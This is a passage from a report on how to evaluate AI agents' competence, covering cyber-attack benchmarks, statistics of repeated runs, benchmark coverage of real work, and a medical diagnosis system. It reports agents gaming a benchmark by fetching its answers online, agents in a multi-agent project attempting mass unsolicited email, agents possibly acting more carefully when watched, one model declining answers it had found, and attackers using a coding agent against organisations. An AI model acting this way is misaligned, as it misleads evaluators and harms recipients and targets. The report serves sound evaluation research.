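Agents have also succeeded against real software. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use real systems. OpenAI's tests include ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and a newer version limited to flaws from June to August 2026. The table compares two models, which both ran without their usual safeguards on the two ExploitBench tests and Zero Energy.

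| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| FrontierCyber | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |
| Zero Energy | No successful runs | 11 of 11 completed runs |

OpenAI made the newer version because models might have seen the older flaws in training. GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 39% of its score on the older version, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell to 7%. The recent flaws may simply be harder, but familiarity with the old ones probably explains some of the drop. GPT-5.6 Sol's results are a reason for caution about inferring from closed tests, because nobody would have guessed from its 78.5% alone that it would fail every run on Zero Energy.

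GPT-6 Astra's abilities on real software still have limits. It solved none of the FrontierCyber challenges that Irregular classes as Elite. But it found and used two previously unknown flaws during OpenAI's tests, and experts found that it could break through the protections of hardened browsers and operating systems. OpenAI rates the model's cyber ability as "Critical", which it defines as being able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

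Much less is known about networks with a security team at work. AISI noted that its earlier ranges lacked active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alerts. Their absence could matter a great deal. If an intruder takes 300 actions and each has a 1% chance of alerting somebody, the intruder goes unnoticed only about 5% of the time. But an agent might take fewer or quieter actions if alerts counted against it, and an alert is useful only if somebody responds in time. There seems to be no published success rate for the newest models against a defended company network.

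Agents have got into some live systems. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations, with the agent doing roughly 80% to 90% of the work. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means. We can't calculate a success rate from these cases because nobody has published how many comparable systems kept the agents out.

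AI-assisted attacks are now increasing outside tests. In September there was still no rise in attacks to match the record number of software fixes, but two months later the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked increase, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers mostly combined widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and the organisations most at risk were those that had neglected basic security.

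## The evidence a claim of broad competence needs

Using a score to support a claim about other work requires several inferences, and any of them can fail while the rest hold. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's ExploitBench score may have been accurate even though the model's success didn't carry over to Zero Energy.

### From a score to a claim

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity in the 1950s because nobody can observe a trait such as anxiety directly. They could only observe people's answers to a test and argue that the trait explained them. An agent's "coding ability" or "research judgement" is a construct in the same sense. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, later proposed setting out the whole argument as a chain of inferences and checking each one. For an agent, the chain might look like this:

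1. The score is right, meaning that the agent did what the scoring rule was meant to measure. Testers can support this by regrading a sample of results by hand and reading the logs for shortcuts.
2. The score would repeat. Testers run the same agent on the same tasks again and report how much the results vary.
3. The result holds for similar tasks. Testers use tasks written after the model's training and change the wording, tools and data.
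4. The result holds for the real job. Testers compare the tasks with what the job consists of, then try the agent in the job and measure what happens.

A benchmark score is often poor evidence of competence even on the benchmark's own tasks. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks, for 21,730 runs in all, and searched the logs with help from a language model. Some agents had looked for the benchmark's answers on Hugging Face instead of solving the task. Others booked flights with the wrong credit card, which would be a serious error with a real customer. One scaffold contained leaked data, so the group discarded its results.

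They also found errors that made agents look worse. Agents on one benchmark are told not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information but declined to answer because it wasn't sure it had enough.

Strong evidence for one inference doesn't make up for a gap in another. If the checker is faulty, a thousand runs give a precise estimate of how often the agent passes the checker, not how often it completes the task.

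### A ladder of claims

Stronger claims need more evidence. The table lists four claims from weakest to strongest, and each needs the evidence in its own row and in every row above it.

| Claim about the agent | Minimum evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| It has done this once | One complete run, with its log, its cost and a record of all human help | How often it would succeed |
| It does this reliably in this setting | Many runs, their number fixed in advance and all of them reported | Whether a small change would stop it |
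| It does this in settings it has not seen | New environments, altered conditions and, where the work has opponents, opponents who adapt | Whether the job contains other kinds of work |
| It does this occupation's work | A sample of whole jobs, a comparison with people who have the same information and tools, and a live trial | How it handles rare events and later changes |

The published iPhone app supports the claim that an agent has done something once. One success can be enough for an app store deciding whether to prepare for automated submissions, or for a security team that learns an agent has broken into a network like theirs. But an employer needs to know how often the agent succeeds and what each success costs. If an agent succeeds in 20% of runs at $50 a run, each success costs $250 on average, plus the cost of working out which runs succeeded.

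The composition problem arises in moving from unseen settings to a whole occupation. An agent could pass tests of every listed task in bookkeeping, each in several unfamiliar companies, and still lose track of a client's affairs over a year. Testers therefore have to sample whole jobs as well as tasks. They also need to know how well people do on the same jobs, because a 60% success rate would be poor if competent people manage 95% and remarkable if they manage 30%.

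### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose an agent succeeds in its only attempt. If its true success rate were below 5%, this would happen less than 5% of the time, so we can exclude those rates by the usual standard of one-sided 95% confidence. Any rate from 5% to 100% remains possible.

For n runs without a failure, the highest failure rate q that we can't exclude satisfies

(1 − q)^n = 0.05,

which gives q of roughly 3/n when n is large.

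| Runs, all successful | Highest failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The second row lists GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 completed runs on Zero Energy. These results show that the model usually succeeds there, but they would not be surprising even if it failed one time in five or six. To exclude failure rates above 1%, a tester needs 299 runs if none fail, or 473 if one does.

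All this assumes the testers fixed the number of runs beforehand. If they were prepared to try up to ten times and publish the first success, one success rules out only success rates below about 0.5%.

Long tasks make large samples expensive. The runs in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 each, so 299 of them would cost about $550. A single run of the iPhone experiment cost nearly twice that.

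Running ten tasks 30 times each is an easy way to reach 300 runs, but it measures an agent's reliability on those ten tasks only. If the agent's failures are concentrated in certain tasks, as GPT-6 Astra's were on ShellBench, it could complete all ten without a failure and still fail on 26% of all tasks of the same kind.

Running more tests of the same kind doesn't show how an agent handles situations the testers didn't sample. Suppose a shop gets 10% of its customer requests in the Christmas season, and an agent correctly handles 299 ordinary requests from June. That result puts its failure rate on ordinary requests below about 1%, with 95% confidence, but it might still fail on every Christmas request. Its failure rate over the year could then be as high as 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 10.9%, and more testing on June requests couldn't bring that limit below 10%.

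### Which work the benchmarks cover

This problem affects benchmarks as a group. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks, against O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and the work they involve. A language model matched a sample of 10,288 tasks to kinds of work. Two people checked 90 of these tasks and agreed with its matches about 90% of the time.

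Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5% of work domains and 85.4% of skills. These figures match 13 of the catalogue's 23 job families and 35 of its 41 skills, so they seem to measure coverage of broad categories, not individual work activities. A category counts as covered if even one benchmark task falls in it. The benchmarks therefore cover much less of what people do at work than 56.5% suggests.

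The tasks are spread very unevenly across the covered categories. Most involve computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. In management, 88% of tasks are digital, but the field accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples. For legal work, the figures are 70% and 0.3%. The examples focus mostly on getting information and working with computers, and largely leave out dealing with other people.

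Wang and colleagues attribute this to designers preferring work that they can describe in a short instruction and check easily. If they are right, work that is hard to score is the most likely to be missing.

A benchmark can have many tasks and still cover few domains. WebShop, the simulated online shop from the training experiments, has 12,251 tasks and covers 8.7% of the domains, while GDPval, a set of 220 professional tasks from OpenAI, covers 47.8%. Coverage has probably improved, since the 43 benchmarks don't include some newer ones, such as Agents' Last Exam, which spans 55 fields.

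### Predicting results from task demands

Since nobody can test every kind of work, it would help to predict results on untested tasks from results on tested ones. ADeLe, short for AI evaluation with Demand Levels, is a method for doing this. Its developers, the ADeLe Team, defined 18 abilities, including attention, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge of various subjects. The method has four steps:

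1. For each ability, experts write a scale that describes what a task at each level demands.
2. The team rates every test question on all 18 scales.
3. They run a model on the questions and record how its success falls as each demand rises, which gives a profile of the model.
4. For a new task, they rate its demands and compare them with the profile to predict whether the model will succeed.

The quality of the predictions was measured with AUROC, the probability that the method gave a higher chance of success to a random question the model got right than to a random question it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Across 15 models, the method averaged 0.82 on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.80 on tasks it had not seen. The small drop suggests that the demands capture something that carries over across tasks.

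Those models only go up to OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and they answered questions instead of acting over many steps. We don't know whether a similar set of scales would predict how well an agent runs a shop. A scale for noticing that a request leaves something out might be hard to write, because whoever rates the task has to notice the omission first.

The same ratings can test construct validity. For 14 benchmarks, the team compared the abilities that the designers claimed to measure with those the questions demanded. SciBench had the highest overlap, at 40%, apparently because the two lists contained five different abilities and shared two of them. Nine of the 14 had no overlap. These figures depend partly on how the team translated each designer's claims into its own 18 abilities, but they are a reason not to infer what a benchmark measures from its name.

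The ADeLe Team also points out a limitation of the kind of analysis that Epoch AI used to find a common factor in benchmark scores. Such an analysis can detect only abilities on which models differ, so it misses any ability that every current model lacks. Benchmark scores can therefore have a strong common factor even if all the models share a weakness, and that weakness could be enough to keep them all from doing some occupation's work.

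### Reporting the model, tools and scaffold separately

A benchmark score measures a whole system, including the model, its tools, its scaffold and the amount of computing it uses. According to *Stop Reporting System-Level AI Reasoning as Individual Model Capability*, GPT-5.5 scores 41.4% on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of expert-level academic questions. GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with tools and several lines of reasoning run in parallel, scores 57.2%, but leaderboards list both as "GPT-5.5".

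Both figures are correct, and 57.2% is more useful to someone who pays for GPT-5.5 Pro, because they get the whole system. But a reader who compares that figure with the score of another company's bare model will credit the underlying model with 15.8 points that came from elsewhere. The paper found many undisclosed differences of this kind in a pilot audit of 26 leaderboard entries from 11 benchmarks, and it proposes that every score be reported with the computing used to get it.

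Like-for-like comparisons of models have been rare. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues found earlier tests of four or more of their models with the same scaffold on only two of their nine benchmarks. Their own tests produced some unexpected results. Setting a model to reason for longer lowered its accuracy more often than not, and on one science benchmark the small model o4-mini matched GPT-5's score of 30% at about a fifth of the cost. These are 2025 models, so the particular results may not hold for current ones.

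A model's name can be ambiguous. The group found that some providers replace the model behind a name without notice, and that resellers may offer differently compressed versions of a model under the same name. A useful report therefore gives the model's version and provider, the date, the reasoning setting, the scaffold and tools, the number of attempts, how the testers chose among them, and the cost. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a result still applies after an update.

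### Rules for open-world evaluations

Large samples and strict comparisons mostly suit short tasks. For long, real tasks, Kapoor and colleagues recommend open-world evaluations, in which testers give an agent one or a few tasks and read closely what it did. They describe five dimensions on which an evaluation can be more or less open-world: whether it takes place among live users and services, how long and complex the task is, how few tasks there are, whether people may help with incidental obstacles, and whether testers read the logs instead of relying on a single score. No single dimension is decisive. They count the experiment in which Claude agents wrote a compiler as open-world, although it ran in an isolated environment, because it meets most of the other criteria.

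They make six recommendations:

1. Specify the construct. Testers should state which ability they are measuring and what would follow from success. People disagreed about the compiler partly because it was unclear whether the test was about producing working code or code good enough for professional use.
2. Document interventions, including when, why and how people helped.
3. Analyse the logs and release them, so that others can check the conclusions.
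4. Monitor the agent during the run. In AI Village, a project where several agents pursue shared goals, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.
5. Do dry runs first, to find faults in the scaffold and the scoring.
6. Report the cost.

Almost every earlier open-world evaluation reportedly lacked at least one of four things: a clear definition of what it measured, a record of interventions, public logs or the cost.

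An open-world evaluation that follows all six rules still has weaknesses. It gives good evidence that a result holds outside the laboratory but poor evidence that the result would repeat. With so few runs, chance differences can exceed the differences between agents, so the method can't rank them. Judging the work takes experts and a lot of time, and logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so reviewers will miss things. When people help, it is harder to tell how much the agent did. The internet also changes, so a later agent might find a published account of the iPhone experiment and follow it, in which case its success wouldn't show the same thing as an earlier agent's.

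Agents may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent it was being tested, reasoning that an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can publish one, whatever it believed at the time. That reasoning works for the claim that an agent has done something once, but less well for claims about reliable or honest conduct, because an agent that is careful when it expects somebody to read its logs may be less careful in real use.

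### Microsoft's diagnostic system

A recent medical study shows how the ladder applies to a strong result. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a paper in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. It correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80%, compared with 47%.

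*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in an earlier version of the study, which turned 304 published cases into interactive ones. The physician or AI system sees two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests or commits to a final diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only what the physician or system asks for.

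If a test isn't in the file, the gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the case, because the doctor would learn from "not available" that the test did not lead toward the diagnosis. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as problematic, and concluded that none had given away the diagnosis.

Another model judges whether the final diagnosis is close enough to the published one that treatment would stay largely the same. Physicians regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the model on five, mostly because they found its grading too strict. This is good evidence that the scores are right.

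MAI-DxO is a scaffold in which one language model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely illnesses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches the cost and one checks the panel's work. The 2025 results show what the scaffold contributed.

| 2025 results | Correct | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, without reference materials | 20% | $2,963 |
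| OpenAI's o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, set for highest accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With o3, nearly all the advantage over physicians came from the model, and the scaffold mainly cut the cost of testing, by more than two thirds. With models from other families included, the scaffold raised accuracy by 11 points on average. A headline figure for "MAI-DxO" would not show how much of the result came from the model and how much from the scaffold.

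The Science result supports a fairly strong claim. With 304 cases, the margin of error on 83% is about four points, so chance can't explain the lead. The system also had to decide what to find out, in what order and when to stop, without a list of options. Many benchmarks don't test that judgement. In the 2025 version, the group set aside the 56 newest cases during development, many of which appeared after the models' training ended. The emergency cases add a second kind of patient. The study shows that the system diagnoses simulated cases of these two kinds more accurately than generalists do, and gives some evidence about settings the system had not seen.

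MAI-DxO's advantage over physicians depends on which physicians are tested and what they may use. A Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), adds an accuracy figure of 22% for physicians without reference materials. The system was thus 3.8 times as accurate as physicians working from memory, 2.3 times as accurate as physicians with textbooks and the internet, and 1.7 times as accurate on the more typical cases. The report also repeats an objection from TechCrunch that hospitals normally send the hardest cases to specialists or teams, whom the study didn't test.

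Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study closer to clinical practice, in which an OpenAI model diagnosed real patients whom a Boston emergency department had already treated. Human Progress, apparently describing the same study, gives figures of about 67% for the model and 50% to 55% for physicians in the early stages of a visit. The lead is smaller than in Microsoft's simulations, though the models, cases and scoring all differ.

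HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports on another study, in which language models were accurate at naming the final illness but worse at listing the illnesses that could explain the symptoms, a weakness that a final diagnosis can hide. Doctors need that list early on, when they decide what to rule out.

A claim that MAI-DxO can do a doctor's diagnostic work in clinics would still need several kinds of evidence:

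- Conversations with real patients. The gatekeeper replies in clinical language and knows the whole file, whereas patients forget things, misunderstand questions and sometimes conceal the answer.
- Patients with nothing seriously wrong. Each of the journal's cases ends in a published diagnosis, so they can't show how often the system would send a healthy person for tests. If it ordered an unnecessary biopsy for 2% of 10,000 such patients, 200 people would have one.
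- A comparison with specialists on the hardest cases, and with doctors who have an AI assistant of their own.
- Patients' health afterwards. As EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes, the simulation did not establish outcomes for patients.
- A record of how often doctors overruled the system, and how long they spent supervising it.

A trial would also need about 3,000 patients, with no serious harm among them, to exclude a rate of serious harm above 1 in 1,000. Microsoft has arranged a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. EconoTimes described it as planned, but according to the Korean report it has begun.

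### Can anyone meet these demands?

A critic might object that no system could meet these demands, because nobody can test every situation a job might produce, and a sceptic can always ask for one more test. People don't meet the standard either, since medical schools don't observe 3,000 consultations without harm before they let a student become a doctor.

The objection is right that no finite test proves an agent will cope with every future situation, and anyone who demands such proof will never accept any agent. The ladder requires only that the claim be no stronger than the evidence, and most decisions need only a modest claim. A company that wants an agent to sort invoices, with a person checking the unusual ones, doesn't need to know whether the agent could replace an accountant. It needs evidence of how well the agent sorts invoices and recognises the unusual ones.

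The comparison with people is fair up to a point. An examiner can infer a lot from a few questions because people who pass an exam tend to share many abilities it doesn't test. Someone who can diagnose a rare disease can almost certainly tell when a patient is frightened. We can't assume that the same abilities go together in an AI system, as the gap between performance on hard mathematics and on simple visual questions shows. New doctors also spend years under supervision before they work alone, which is a long live trial with logged human help.

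AI systems can go through a similar process, in some ways more easily. An agent can first work alongside a person without acting, so that testers can compare its decisions with the person's. It can then act with approval, and later alone on the kinds of case where it has done well. A hospital group that sees 1,000 suitable patients a week would have 3,000 supervised cases in three weeks, although it would take longer to learn how the patients fared. Evidence about one copy of an agent also applies to every identical copy in the same setting, which is never true of people. But an update to the model may make some of that evidence out of date, and testers then have to repeat at least part of the work.

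Both sides can agree in advance on which result would count, so that the standard doesn't rise after every success. For MAI-DxO, they might set the number of patients and the maximum rate of missed serious illness, and name a group of specialists for comparison. If the system then met the standard, the sceptic would have to accept the claim for that kind of clinic.

How much evidence to require also depends on what would happen without the agent. A patient who could see a good specialist the same day gains little from a system with an uncertain error rate, but one with no doctor within reach might reasonably accept much weaker evidence, as long as nobody overstates it.
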